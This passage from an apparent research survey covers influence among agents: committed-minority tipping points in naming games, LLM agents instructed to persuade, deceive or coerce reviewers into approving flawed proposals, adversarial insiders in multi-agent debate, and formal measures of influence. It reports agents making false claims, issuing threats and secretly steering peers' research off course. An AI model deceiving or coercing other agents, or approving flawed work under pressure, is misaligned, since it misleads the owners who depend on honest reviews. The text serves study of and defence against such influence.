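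Xie and colleagues found similar behaviour in random networks. Real social networks contain tight communities, each of which can settle on its own opinion and keep it. *The Naming Game in Social Networks* (2010) reports that a small number of well-chosen committed agents can bring the whole network to one opinion. Someone with few agents to place would therefore benefit from knowing the network's structure.

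### Committed minorities among people

Centola, Becker and colleagues tested the idea with people in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018). They recruited 194 participants for an online game and divided them into ten groups (*Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms*, 2024). Participants repeatedly tried to agree on a name for a face. They earned money for agreeing (Annenberg School for Communication, *Research Finds Tipping Point for Large-Scale Social Change*). Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers introduced confederates who always used a different one. The share of confederates ranged from 15 to 35 per cent across the groups.

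Minorities that reached the critical size of 25 per cent consistently overturned the established name. *The 25 percent tipping point for social change*, the researchers' own summary in Atlas of Science, contrasts this result with standard economic theory, which suggests that a population will change only if 51 per cent of its members start the change.

The models and the experiment probably give different thresholds because people are slower to give up a word than agents in the naming game are. This can be seen in a simplified model in which each person uses the name that came up most often in their last few conversations. Let p be the committed share and q the share of the whole population that uses the new name. If people remember three conversations, the new name was in the majority with probability 3q² − 2q³, so q settles where

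q = p + (1 − p)(3q² − 2q³)

When p is above 1/9, or about 11 per cent, the only solution is q = 1, and everyone switches. If people remember 12 conversations and toss a coin when the names are tied, the same calculation gives a threshold of about 24 per cent. With an extremely long memory, the threshold approaches 50 per cent, close to the figure from standard economic theory. If people copy only their last partner, there is no threshold. This fits a result in *The emergence of consensus* that a single committed agent can lead the population in the Moran process, a model of simple copying.

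Agents in the naming game have very short memories, since one successful conversation makes them forget the other opinion. Their threshold of about 10 per cent is close to that for a memory of three conversations. This shows that memory alone could account for a gap of this size, but not that the participants remembered exactly 12 conversations.

The transition is also near the experimental result in a different model of social change. In *Collective patterns of social diffusion are shaped by individual inertia and trend-seeking*, a simulated population of 1,000 always began to change within 150 steps if more than 25 per cent were committed, and didn't change within 50,000 steps if fewer than 19 per cent were. Between those percentages, the delay depended on how many of the uncommitted agents were "explorers", one of the model's behavioural types.

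The figure of 25 per cent should not be treated as a constant of human behaviour. It comes from ten groups, and with so few groups the experiment can locate the threshold only roughly. The participants also had no reason to prefer one name to another, apart from wanting to match their partners. People who profit from an existing norm, or who care about it for its own sake, might resist a much larger minority. (Committed minorities among language-model agents belong to "Influence through messages between language-model agents".)

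## Influence through messages between language-model agents

A committed agent in the naming game affects the others only through the word it uses. An agent built on a language model can also give reasons, report facts and make threats. Agents that receive its messages read them along with their own instructions before deciding what to do.

An agent that cannot observe another agent's mixed strategy has to estimate it before choosing a best response. A message can change this estimate without changing the strategy or the payoff functions. In the two-provider game, suppose agent 2 estimates that agent 1 is equally likely to pick either provider. Agent 2 then expects a payoff of 4.5 from the fast provider and 3 from the slow one, so it picks the fast one. If agent 1 writes that it will take the fast provider, and agent 2 raises its estimate of that probability to 90 per cent, agent 2 expects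 3.3 from the fast provider and 3.8 from the slow one, so it switches.

A careful reader would also ask what the sender would have written if the facts were different. Suppose half of all proposals are sound, and a reviewer gains 1 for approving a sound proposal, loses 4 for approving a flawed one and gets 0 for rejecting. It therefore approves only if the proposal is more than 80 per cent likely to be sound. Agents with sound proposals always say that they are sound, and agents with flawed ones say the same with probability q. Given this claim, the chance that the proposal is sound is 1/(1 + q), which is above 80 per cent only if q is below one quarter. If every agent would make the claim, it carries no information. An agent known to want approval even for flawed proposals therefore can't sway a fully rational reviewer with claims the reviewer can't check, only one that trusts such claims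 more than it should.

### Persuasion, deception and coercion

Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, measured how far language-model agents can steer one another. They distinguish three ways of doing so:

- In *persuasion*, an agent provides information, arguments or framings that the target takes into its reasoning, and the requested action becomes the one the target prefers.
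- In *deception*, an agent gives the target false information, so the target reasons from false premises.
- In *coercion*, an agent threatens and imposes costs, and the target changes its behaviour to avoid or reduce them.

Deception passes the test for indirect control if the game already contains the channel, because a false message changes only what the target believes. The same is true of persuasion that changes only beliefs. But Smith and colleagues also count cases in which the target's preferences change, which changes its payoff function. Changes in beliefs and preferences are hard to tell apart in language models, because their owner's instructions and other agents' messages both reach them as text. One practical check is whether a reviewer still applies its owner's policy. A message that convinces the reviewer that some code meets the policy changes only a belief, but if the message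 makes it stop applying the policy, its goal has changed.

Coercion counts as indirect control for the same reason as punishment, provided that the sender could already impose the penalty and the penalty isn't a fine or a cut in the target's reward. In the coercion runs of Smith and colleagues' experiments, the influencing agent had extra tools that let it cause trouble for the target or raise the risk of harm to a named person. The agent's use of these tools was indirect control, but giving it the tools changed the rules of the game, so the effect of coercion in the study combines the two.

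### Influence over reviewers

In three of the study's five environments, a reviewer has to approve or reject a proposal by comparing it with a written standard. The proposal is a piece of code, a software feature that must comply with data protection law, or a scientific report that must follow a plan registered in advance. Each proposal has a flaw that justifies rejection, and the reviewer has tools for checking the documents.

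Six models took turns as the influencer. The reviewer was Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemma 4 31B or GPT-5.4 mini, and could be a different model from the influencer or a copy of it. In the baseline runs, the influencer presented the proposal and accepted the reviewer's decision. In the other runs, it had instructions to win approval by persuasion, deception or coercion. The table shows how much each instruction changed the approval rate, in percentage points.

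| Environment | Persuasion | Deception | Coercion |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Data protection review** | +16.2 | +36.9 | No significant change |
| **Code review** | +27.4 | +31.4 | +13.9 |
| **Methodology review** | +10.4 | +13.6 | +8.6 |
| **All three** | +18.9 | +31.2 | +5.7 |

Part of this increase may come from the influencer asking more than once. A baseline run ended at the reviewer's first decision, but a run with an influence instruction continued after a rejection, with up to four messages from each side. In the deception runs, approval was 18 points above the baseline even when graders detected no false claim from the influencer. Smith and colleagues therefore also estimated the effect of actual influence attempts by subtracting this kind of excess. The estimate fell from about 42 to 36 points for deception and from about 10 to 6 for coercion, but stayed at about 20 for persuasion.

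The three instructions also produced overlapping behaviour. The persuasion prompt forbade invented facts, but 57 per cent of persuasion runs contained a false claim. When Smith and colleagues excluded runs that broke the instructions, persuasion still raised approval by 17.7 points, so the effect doesn't depend on false claims.

The threats themselves probably didn't persuade anyone. None of the reviewers' approval messages cited a threat as a reason, and nearly all approvals after a threat came either in the reviewer's first reply or after the influencer had also argued its case. When reviewers rejected a proposal after a threat, they named the coercion 80 per cent of the time and usually added that it had no bearing on their assessment. However, Smith and colleagues point out that reviewers might have yielded to the threats and used the arguments to save face, and the messages alone cannot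 rule this out.

### Influence over peers

The other two environments have no reviewer. In one, two agents negotiate a meeting time for their users. The influencer scores 1 for its preferred slot, 0.5 for an acceptable one, and 0 for an inconvenient one or no agreement.

| | Preferred slot | No agreement | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Persuasion** | 36.3% | 34.9% | No significant change |
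| **Deception** | 69.7% | 13.4% | +0.29 |
| **Coercion** | 53.5% | 44.7% | +0.04 |

In the baseline runs, the influencer got its preferred slot only 2.7 per cent of the time. With persuasion it got the slot much more often, but the average score didn't rise because many negotiations broke down. The breakdowns happened mostly when the target was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which tended to offer a compromise that the influencer refused. People who tried to extort their partners in D'Arcangelo and colleagues' games had the same problem when the partners had no reason to give in.

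In the last environment, two agents research the same problem and share a forum. The influencer secretly tries to steer the other agent's research in an unproductive direction. Smith and colleagues tested only persuasion here. Persuasion raised the share of runs in which the other agent substantially changed direction by 21.4 percentage points on average, and by more than 62 points when both agents were Claude Sonnet 4.6. This measure is less objective than an approval, because another language model judged how far the research had moved.

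### Whether the targets were too compliant

Agents in a laboratory may give way more easily than agents with real responsibilities. In their study, Smith and colleagues ran the reviewers with reasoning mode switched off, and a deployed reviewer might think for longer before approving anything. They also didn't control for whether the agents recognised the situation as a test.

However, the reviewers didn't comply with everything. The next table shows the study's estimates for each reviewer, averaged over the influencers it faced. These estimates cover only runs in which the influencer used the assigned method and followed its other instructions.

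| Reviewer | Persuasion, data protection | Deception, data protection | Persuasion, code |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | −1 | −3 | +26 |
| **Gemma 4 31B** | +23 | +62 | +37 |
| **GPT-5.4 mini** | +30 | +73 | +22 |

A reviewer's resistance to influence depends on the task as well as the model, so an owner cannot infer it from a test in a different setting. Claude Sonnet 4.6, probably the most capable of the three reviewers, resisted influence in the data protection setting. In code review, however, it was slightly easier to persuade than GPT-5.4 mini, and Claude Opus 4.6 raised Sonnet's approval rate by 64 points.

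The influencers could also refuse their instructions, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did in 95 per cent of the runs in which it was told to coerce. An interested party can choose the instructions for a language-model agent it controls, but the agent may not follow them, much as Brafman and Tennenholtz's robot may fail to move when instructed to.

### Conventions in populations of language-model agents

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran the naming game with agents that all used the same language model. At each step, two randomly chosen agents pick a name from a list of letters at the same time. Each gains 100 points if the names match and loses 50 if they don't. Each agent's prompt lists both players' choices and the points from its last few interactions, usually five. The prompt describes a game with one partner and never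 mentions a population, so nothing in it rewards agreement across the group.

Populations of 24 agents choosing from ten letters still agreed on a shared name with all four models, as did larger populations of up to 200 agents. A convention can spread because agents keep names that work. When Llama 3.1 agents had two names to choose from, Q and M, an agent that matched its first partner repeated its choice 99.4 per cent of the time, and one that did not match switched 97.3 per cent of the time.

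The group's choice can be biased even when its members initially are not. The Llama 3.1 agents chose Q and M about equally often on their first move, but all 40 populations settled on M. A preference for M appeared once agents had some history. An agent that had failed with M and then with Q returned to M 85 per cent of the time, but one that had failed with Q and then with M returned to Q only 45 per cent of the time. In Ashery and colleagues' terms, the name that populations tend to settle on is the *strong* convention and the other is the *weak* one.

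They then tested committed minorities. Each population started with everyone using one name and remembering nothing else. These are the numbers of committed agents needed to overturn the existing convention:

| Model | Agents | To overturn the strong convention | To overturn the weak convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3 70B** | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| **Llama 3.1 70B** | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
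| **Claude 3.5 Sonnet** | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| **Llama 2 70B** | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

The zero means that the population abandoned the weak convention without any committed agents. Someone who controls one agent could therefore change the convention in some of these populations but not in others, depending on which name the agents already used. Llama 2, the least advanced of the four models, was the hardest to switch to another convention, so capability doesn't explain the differences between models.

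The percentages are rough because Ashery and colleagues ran each test only ten times, or three times for Llama 3, and one agent is 4 per cent of a population of 24. Not all of them are comparable, because the Llama 3 agents remembered three interactions and the others five. In the simplified model of memory in the last section, that difference alone would raise the threshold from about 11 to 16.5 per cent.

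All four models are now old, and later work uses newer models or more careful measurements. *Indirect tipping* (2026) covers populations of 100 to 10,000 agents and finds that, as the population grows, chance matters less and the critical size of the minority approaches the value a mean-field model predicts. An attacker who knew how a single agent responds to its memory could therefore calculate the minority needed in a large population. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) defines the critical size as the smallest share that overturns the convention in half of all runs, and tests each share with 200 runs.

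### One adversarial member in a debate

In *multi-agent debate*, several language models answer a question, read one another's answers and arguments, and revise their own answers. The final result is usually the majority answer. An adversarial member can push the group toward a wrong answer through its own vote and by influencing the other members' answers.

An adversarial agent can lower a group's accuracy more by persuading other agents than by its vote alone. Suppose five agents answer a yes-or-no question by majority vote, each is right 70 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right 84 per cent of the time. If one agent is an adversary that always votes for the wrong answer, three of the other four must be right, which happens 65 per cent of the time. If the adversary also persuades one other agent in every debate, the remaining three must all be right,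 and the group's accuracy drops to 34 per cent.

In *Persuasion from Within* (2026), one insider trained as an adversary reduced the accuracy of the agents' majority answer from 69.1 to 25.6 per cent. An earlier attack on the same system had reduced it to 46.3 per cent. The insider had little effect when it could directly reach only one other agent, either because it was at the end of a chain or because its only link was to a stubborn central agent.

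Debate also makes groups more uniform even without an adversary. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) reports that one round of debate removed almost all disagreement, and that by the third round every wrong decision was unanimous. Most of this convergence came from agents reconsidering their answers and moving towards the answers they were shown, and the arguments added little.

In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and Kumar (2026) compared debate with *reflection*, in which each agent reconsiders its answer alone. Debate increased the rate of unanimous wrong answers by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points. The researchers also made agents choose an answer before writing any reasoning. With one model, when an agent changed its answer during debate, this early choice matched the new answer 65.4 per cent of the time, compared with 22.3 per cent during reflection. In debate, the agent had often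 settled on the new answer before working through the reasons for it. The same text also had a substantially different influence when the researchers attributed it to the agent reading it instead of to another agent.

### Defences against one influential member

The simplest defence is to take the vote on agents' independent answers, before any discussion. An adversary still has its own vote but cannot influence anyone else's. This seems to reduce accuracy only slightly. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026), five GPT-4o agents answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions on their own and then either reflected or read one another's full reasoning. The majority was right 77.35 per cent of the time in both cases, although sharing the reasoning used 57 per cent more tokens. On questions where the agents had disagreed, reading the reasoning raised individual agents' accuracy from 42.2 to 45.9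 per cent. Batra and colleagues found that debate improved slightly on the initial vote for some kinds of question.

If the agents must debate, their owner should check their answers first. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, an extra vote to verify the group's answer corrected errors when held before the debate but not after it. Such a check works by finding disagreement, which the debate had already removed.

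Filtering messages is less effective. Three filters in *Persuasion from Within* raised the honest agents' accuracy under attack from 25.4 per cent to between 32.3 and 46.1 per cent, compared with about 68 per cent without an adversary. The insider's messages were well formed and persuasive, so they contained little that the filters could detect.

Training the honest agents against an earlier version of the insider worked much better. They scored 68.8 per cent under attack and 71.3 per cent without one, and they also withstood the earlier attack method, which they had not been trained against. This is encouraging, but the researchers had access to both attacks, and a new kind of adversary might do better. The defence also requires retraining the honest agents, so an owner who can only arrange when they speak would have to use early voting instead.

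### A steering agent that reads every handoff

Having agents answer independently does not help when they have to build on one another's work. Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026) studied such a team in *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*. A planner divides a question into parts, two searchers look for evidence, a verifier checks it, and a summariser writes the answer. The researchers added a *steering agent* to keep the team focused on the overall task. This agent reads each message before it is delivered, along with the task and the earlier messages. It can let the message through, attach a note for the recipients, or return it to the sender for revision.

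An agent that can read everyone's messages before delivery and send them back is a boundary case of indirect control. It leaves the other agents' weights and goals unchanged, and its notes are ordinary messages. But ordinary team members can't intercept messages. This power is closer to that of the supervisor that blocks unwanted events in Ramadge and Wonham's factory, and adding an agent with it changes the rules the other agents operate under.

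Shen and colleagues tested the steering agent before and after training. They scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how many words it shared with the correct one, then averaged the scores over seven sets of questions.

| | Score | Interventions per task | Team's turns per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No steering** | 42.5 | 0 | 9.2 |
| **Untrained, a quarter of turns** | 41.4 | 3.4 | 13.5 |
| **Trained, a quarter of turns** | 46.4 | 2.7 | 10.4 |
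| **Untrained, every handoff** | 35.3 | 10.2 | 24.1 |
| **Trained, every handoff** | 47.8 | 6.0 | 11.9 |

Untrained steering most likely lowered the score because it sent back work that was already good enough. Shen and colleagues describe this fault in verifiers, which can reject correct answers until the team replaces them with wrong ones. No experiment isolates the cause, but several results fit this explanation. Steering at every handoff more than doubled the number of turns, as repeated revisions would. It also lowered scores most on questions that need only one fact, where there is less to correct. On one set of these, the score fell from 48.7 to 28.6. On two of the four sets that require combining several facts, untrained steering raised the score. An untrained steering agent that supervised a single searcher and could only leave notes also raised the average score by 1.8 points.

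The steering agent learned from the results of its interventions. At selected moments in a task, it tried four interventions, and the team continued to the end twice after each one. The team also continued from the same moment without any intervention. Training made an intervention more likely if its average score was above the mean of all five scores. For example, if the team scored 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.3 after the four interventions and 0.8 without one, the mean would be 0.6. Training would reinforce the first two interventions, even though the second did worse than no intervention. This rule therefore improves the agent's choice between interventions but doesn't always teach it when not to intervene.

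A second part of the training taught the steering agent to predict how much an intervention would change the outcome, for better or worse, and to intervene when the predicted change was large. When the trained and untrained versions both had to intervene at every handoff, the team scored 12.5 points higher with the trained one. Timing cannot explain that gap, so the trained version must have written more useful notes or returned messages for better reasons. Its gains came mainly from questions that require several facts. On two of the three sets of single-fact questions, the team scored about three points lower with it than with no steering.

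## Measuring influence, and how it differs from control

Smith and colleagues could measure how much persuasion changed their reviewers' decisions because they also ran the reviews without it. But someone watching a system in use often has only a record of what each agent did. Several formulas exist for estimating influence, and they can give very different results for the same pair of agents.

Suppose a controlled agent chooses A or B, and a partner then copies the choice with probability 0.9 and does the opposite with probability 0.1. An interested party that wants the partner to play A should have the controlled agent always play A. The partner will then play A 90 per cent of the time.

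### Mutual information

*Entropy* measures the uncertainty about an action b:

H(b) = −Σ P(b) log₂ P(b)

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 has an entropy of 0.47 bits. The *mutual information* between the controlled agent's action a and the partner's action b is

I(a; b) = H(b) − H(b | a)

where H(b | a) is the uncertainty about b that remains for someone who knows a.

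If the controlled agent plays each action half the time, so does the partner, and H(b) is 1 bit. Knowing a reduces this to 0.47 bits, so the mutual information is 0.53 bits. If the controlled agent always plays A, the partner plays A with probability 0.9, and knowing a adds no information about b. The mutual information is then zero, even though this policy makes the partner play A as often as any policy can.

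Estimating mutual information requires only a record of both agents' actions, but the record has to be long. If two unrelated agents each choose among four actions with equal probability, the estimate from 20 rounds of play averages more than 0.3 bits, even though the true value is zero.

Fernando, Banarse and Osindero (2025), in *Wanting to be Understood*, used mutual information as a reward. Two agents move around a circle, and each gets a signal when it crosses a stationary object, the other agent, or a "shadow" that stays a fixed distance from the other agent. Each agent receives an *influence* reward when its recent play raises the mutual information between the crossings it causes and those it observes afterwards while standing still. It receives an *impressionability* reward when what it observes predicts what it then does. Neither reward requires access to the other agent's policy.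 Agents trained this way crossed each other far more often than they crossed shadows or objects.

The researchers then gave agent 0 a point for every step that agent 1 spent in one half of the circle and took away a point for every step in the other half. Only agent 0 knew which half was which, and agent 1 earned nothing for its position. With both mutual-information rewards, agent 0 learned to guide agent 1 to the correct half. Guiding became harder when the researchers removed the impressionability reward, so neither agent necessarily gains control when both seek influence. Fernando and colleagues acknowledge as limits that they chose by hand which events to count and that a response after a long delay earns no reward.

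### Transfer entropy

Mutual information is the same in both directions, so it doesn't show which agent leads. Schreiber introduced *transfer entropy* in *Measuring Information Transfer* to add direction and time. Its simplest form, as *Applications of Entropy in Data Analysis and Machine Learning* (2025) gives it, is

T = H(bₜ₊₁ | bₜ) − H(bₜ₊₁ | bₜ, aₜ)

Transfer entropy measures how much the controlled agent's last action helps to predict the partner's next action when the partner's last action is already known. Calculating it requires a record of both agents' actions in time order. For normally distributed variables, it is equivalent to Granger causality, a standard test of whether one time series helps to predict another. *Simple physical systems as a reference for multivariate information dynamics* (2025) describes it as particularly effective at identifying causal relationships.

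But transfer entropy still measures prediction, so it can fall even when the partner copies just as reliably. Suppose the partner copies each of the controlled agent's moves one round later. If the controlled agent chooses at random, the transfer entropy is 0.53 bits. If it alternates between A and B, the transfer entropy falls to 0.21 bits, because the partner's own last move already predicts its next one well. Using the partner's whole history makes the pattern clear and brings the transfer entropy close to zero. *Quantifying causal influences* (2012) gives a copying example in which the transfer entropy is 0 bits but the causal influence should be 1 bit.

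Successful coordination can also hide influence. *Causation Entropy Identifies Indirect Influences, Dominance of Neighbors and Anticipatory Couplings* (2015) shows that when two coupled oscillators synchronise, the transfer entropy between them drops to zero in both directions, because each oscillator's past already contains all the information the other's past could add. By the same reasoning, once a shill had aligned a whole flock, the birds' later headings would show little evidence of its influence.

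### The counterfactual measure

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compare the partner's response to the action the agent took with its average response to the actions the agent might have taken:

c = Σ P(b | a, s) log₂ [P(b | a, s) / P(b | s)]

The sum runs over the partner's actions, and s is the situation. P(b | s) is the partner's average response, with each of the agent's possible actions weighted by how often the agent takes it in that situation. With several partners, the total score is the sum of the scores for each partner.

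| Controlled agent plays A | Half the time | 90% of the time | Always |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Partner plays A** | 50% | 82% | 90% |
| **Mutual information** | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0 |
| **Counterfactual score for playing A** | 0.53 | 0.04 | 0 |
| **Counterfactual score for playing B** | 0.53 | 1.79 | – |

The score's average over the agent's actions equals the mutual information in that situation, so the score has the same problem. An agent that always plays A scores zero, and one that nearly always plays A gets a high score when it plays B. Weighting A and B equally, whatever the agent usually does, would avoid this and give 0.53 in every column.

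The formula requires knowing how the partner would have responded to actions the agent didn't take. Jaques and colleagues first took these responses from the partner's policy. Later they trained each agent to predict the others' actions from observed play, and rewarded influence only when the partner was in view, where the predictions were more accurate.

In two games, agents received the influence score as an addition to their usual reward. Both games involve collecting apples, and agents do better as a group if they cooperate. Groups trained with the added reward earned more than groups trained without it. In one run, the influencing agent moved only when it was going for an apple, so its movements showed a partner that there was an apple just outside the partner's view.

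The score measures only how much a partner's behaviour changes. Zhou and colleagues object that this limits its use for encouraging cooperation, because pushing a partner towards a harmful action can score as highly as pushing it towards a helpful one. Their Reciprocators therefore measure the effect on the partner's expected return instead.

Jaques and colleagues recognise that influence can be uncooperative, but argue that influence through messages avoids the problem, because a listener can ignore messages that don't help it. They add that this may depend on repeated interaction, in which a speaker that lies loses its influence. The reviewers in Smith and colleagues' experiments had no such history with the influencer, and deception changed many of their decisions.

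### The effect of an intervention

The most direct approach is to set the controlled agent's action and compare the partner's responses:

P(b = A | do(a = A)) − P(b = A | do(a = B))

Here "do" means that someone sets the agent's action instead of observing what it chooses. In the copying example, the effect is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, whether the agent normally randomises or always plays A. Measuring this effect requires an experiment or a reliable model of the partner.

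Even a causal measure of influence can be zero for an agent that always takes the same action. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) describes a measure that cuts the link between two variables, gives the receiver an independent copy of the sender's variable, and calculates how much the joint distribution changes. If the agent always plays A, the copy is also always A, so cutting the link changes nothing and the measure is zero. By contrast, the intervention gives 0.8 because it includes an action that the agent never takes.

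Averages can also conceal an effect. Suppose a different partner repeats its last move when the controlled agent plays A and switches when the controlled agent plays B. If the partner's last move is equally likely to be A or B, the partner plays A half the time after either action, so the average effect is zero. But given the partner's last move, the controlled agent's action determines the partner's next one. A controlled agent that can see the last move can make the partner play A every time, while one that can't will succeed only half the time. Jaques and colleagues condition on the situation and the partner's internal state, so their score would detect this effect.

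### Empowerment

*Empowerment* measures what an agent could do instead of what it does. It is the highest mutual information that the agent could create between its actions and a later outcome:

E = max over P(a) of I(a; outcome)

If the outcome is the copying partner's action, this measure is 0.53 bits however the controlled agent currently acts, because it uses the highest possible value, which comes from an even mix of the agent's actions. Calculating it requires the probability of each outcome after every possible action.

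The outcome is usually the agent's own future. Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, extend this version to several agents by treating each agent's actions as a signal to its own future state and everyone else's actions as interference. In the simplest case, with two agents that each control one quantity, their formula reduces to

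E₁ = ½ log₂(1 + S / (N + J))

where S is the strength of agent 1's own signal, N is the sensor noise and J is the interference from agent 2. If S is 3, N is 1 and agent 2 does nothing, agent 1 has an empowerment of 1 bit. If agent 2's actions add interference of 2, this falls to 0.5 bits. The agents adjust their strategies in turn until they reach a Nash equilibrium. The method approximates the system as linear for small actions.

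Shah and colleagues applied this to two pendulums joined by an elastic tendon. When each agent maximised its own empowerment and one was much stronger, the stronger one tended to hold itself upright and constrain the other. When they had similar strength, they could get upright together. If one agent instead maximised the other's empowerment, the other got upright in cases where it couldn't have done so alone.

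In another simulation, a flock of 125 agents followed the Vicsek model's averaging rule. The flock aligned, and average empowerment fell steadily. When the agents could also steer to maximise their own empowerment, they split into two streams moving in opposite directions. Every agent kept control over its own heading but none led the flock, so high empowerment is not reliable evidence of leadership.

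Shah and colleagues leave influence over other agents as a possible extension for future work. Jaques and colleagues describe an earlier attempt in which a game character maximised the mutual information between its actions and the player's future state. Such characters tended to just stay near the player.

### A threat, a shared signal and a disturbance

In the two-provider game, agent 2 moves first and takes the slow provider because it believes the controlled agent's threat to take the fast one whatever agent 2 does. The pair of actions is the same every time, so mutual information and transfer entropy are both zero. Changing the controlled agent's action after agent 2 has moved doesn't affect agent 2's choice, because agent 2 is responding to the controlled agent's rule for choosing an action. If the rule were to take whichever provider is left, agent 2 would take the fast one. To detect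 the influence, an experimenter has to change the rule and let agent 2 know about the change.

Two agents see the same signal, which is equally likely to indicate A or B, and each independently follows it 94.7 per cent of the time. They match in about 90 per cent of rounds, so their joint record looks the same as that of the copying partner and an agent that randomises evenly. The mutual information is again 0.53 bits, but forcing one agent to change its action has no effect on the other.

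Transfer entropy is zero if both agents see the signal at the same time and each signal is independent of the last. If the controlled agent sees it one round before the other agent, the transfer entropy is 0.53 bits, although there is still no influence. *Information Flows?* (2015) describes a variant, *causation entropy*, that also conditions on the past of a third process. Causation entropy is zero here if the third process is the signal, but calculating it requires a record of the signal, as does the counterfactual measure. Jaques and colleagues could meet this requirement because they had built every model in the experiment and could store all the inputs.

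**A disturbance.** A partner with four actions always plays its usual one if the controlled agent is quiet, and chooses at random among all four if the agent makes a noise. If the controlled agent is equally likely to be quiet or make a noise, the mutual information is 0.55 bits, slightly more than with the copying partner. But an interested party that wants a particular unusual action can get it only a quarter of the time.

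| | Copying, even mix | Copying, always A | Threat | Shared signal | Disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mutual information (bits)** | 0.53 | 0 | 0 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| **Transfer entropy (bits)** | 0.53 | 0 | 0 | 0, or 0.53 if the agent sees the signal first | 0.55 |
| **Average counterfactual score (bits)** | 0.53 | 0 | 0 | 0, or 0.53 without a record of the signal | 0.55 |
| **Effect of an intervention** | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 for the action, 1 for the rule | 0 | 0.75 |
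| **Empowerment over the partner (bits)** | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0 for the action, 1 for the rule | 0 | 0.56 |
| **Best chance of the desired action** | 90% | 90% | 100% | 50% | 25% |

The desired action is A in the cases of the copying partner and the shared signal. It is the slow provider in the case of the threat, and one of the three unusual actions in the case of the disturbance. The intervention figure for the disturbance is the fall in the partner's use of its usual action, from 100 to 25 per cent.

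The shared signal produces correlation without causal influence. The agent that always plays A does influence its partner, even though their actions are uncorrelated. The disturbance shows that an agent can have causal influence without being able to reach a target. Information measures depend on how distinguishable the partner's responses are, so they give the disturbing agent a slightly higher score than an agent that can get its partner to take either action 90 per cent of the time. Being able to reach one target is still weaker than controllability, which requires being able to reach all of them (see "Which behaviours one player can bring learners to").

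### The incentive to influence

An agent may be able to influence others but have no reason to. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) defines an *incentive to influence* for AI systems that can change what a person wants. A policy influences the person if it produces a different distribution of reward functions over time than a policy that always does nothing. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy for it influences the person.

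Indirect control does not change other agents' reward functions, but the same test can be applied to their actions. Suppose the baseline in the copying example is to toss a coin between A and B. If the controlled agent earns a point whenever its partner plays A, its only optimal policy is always to play A. This raises the partner's use of A from 50 to 90 per cent, so the controlled agent has an incentive to influence its partner, even though the mutual information at the optimum is zero. If the controlled agent earns the same whatever happens, tossing the coin is also optimal, so it has no incentive to influence its partner, although it is still just as able to do so.

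The definition also covers side effects. If the controlled agent earns a point for playing A, whatever the partner does, the partner still ends up playing A 90 per cent of the time. Carroll and colleagues count this as an incentive to influence. They contrast it with the narrower *instrumental control incentive*, which exists only if the agent could change its own payoff by setting the influenced variable directly. The broad definition is safer for someone worried about harm, but it can't distinguish an agent that seeks influence from one that has it by accident.

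How far ahead an agent plans can create or remove its incentive to influence people. In one of their examples, an AI system can turn a user called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob rates the first step at −100, but once he has changed he rates each further step at 100. If the system maximises the total of the ratings Bob gives at each step, influencing him is optimal for any horizon longer than two steps. Planning further ahead can also remove the incentive. Clickbait earns more at first but makes users trust the system less, so a system that plans only one step ahead uses it and one that plans further ahead doesn't.

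The baseline is harder to choose when several agents interact. In the two-provider game, the controlled agent has to use one of the providers, and either choice affects agent 2, so an analyst has to decide what counts as doing nothing. This decision can determine whether there is an incentive.

### What an auditor, a designer and a defender need

To establish whether an agent changed other agents' behaviour, an auditor needs evidence of causal influence. Correlations in the record can suggest where to look, but they miss influence exerted through constant behaviour or successful threats. The best evidence comes from randomly assigning the agent's actions or rules. About 20 trials are enough to detect an effect as large as 0.8. An 80 per cent chance of detecting a change from 50 to 55 per cent, at the usual significance level, requires roughly 1,600 trials with each action. If the auditor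 can't experiment, the record must include everything that might have affected both agents. Before deployment, an auditor can also look for an incentive to influence other agents, which requires the system's objective, a model of the other agents and a baseline.

To tell whether a controlled agent can get other agents to behave in a particular way, a designer needs data on how the others respond to behaviour the controlled agent hasn't tried, or their payoffs and learning rules to predict those responses. The designer must also know what the controlled agent will be able to observe, as the example of the partner that sometimes switches its last move shows.

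A defender has to consider what a hostile agent could make the others do, regardless of what it is doing now. The defender needs the same data as the designer, but targets the outcomes it fears. If the agents' objectives are known, their incentives can help the defender decide which agents to watch first. *One-step adversarial power*, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to Li and Dennis, estimates the most that one agent can reduce another's expected reward with a single action. It compares that action with the agent's usual policy, so an agent that always defects in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma has an adversarial power of zero. A defender would do better to compare the worst action with a fixed baseline, such as cooperation.
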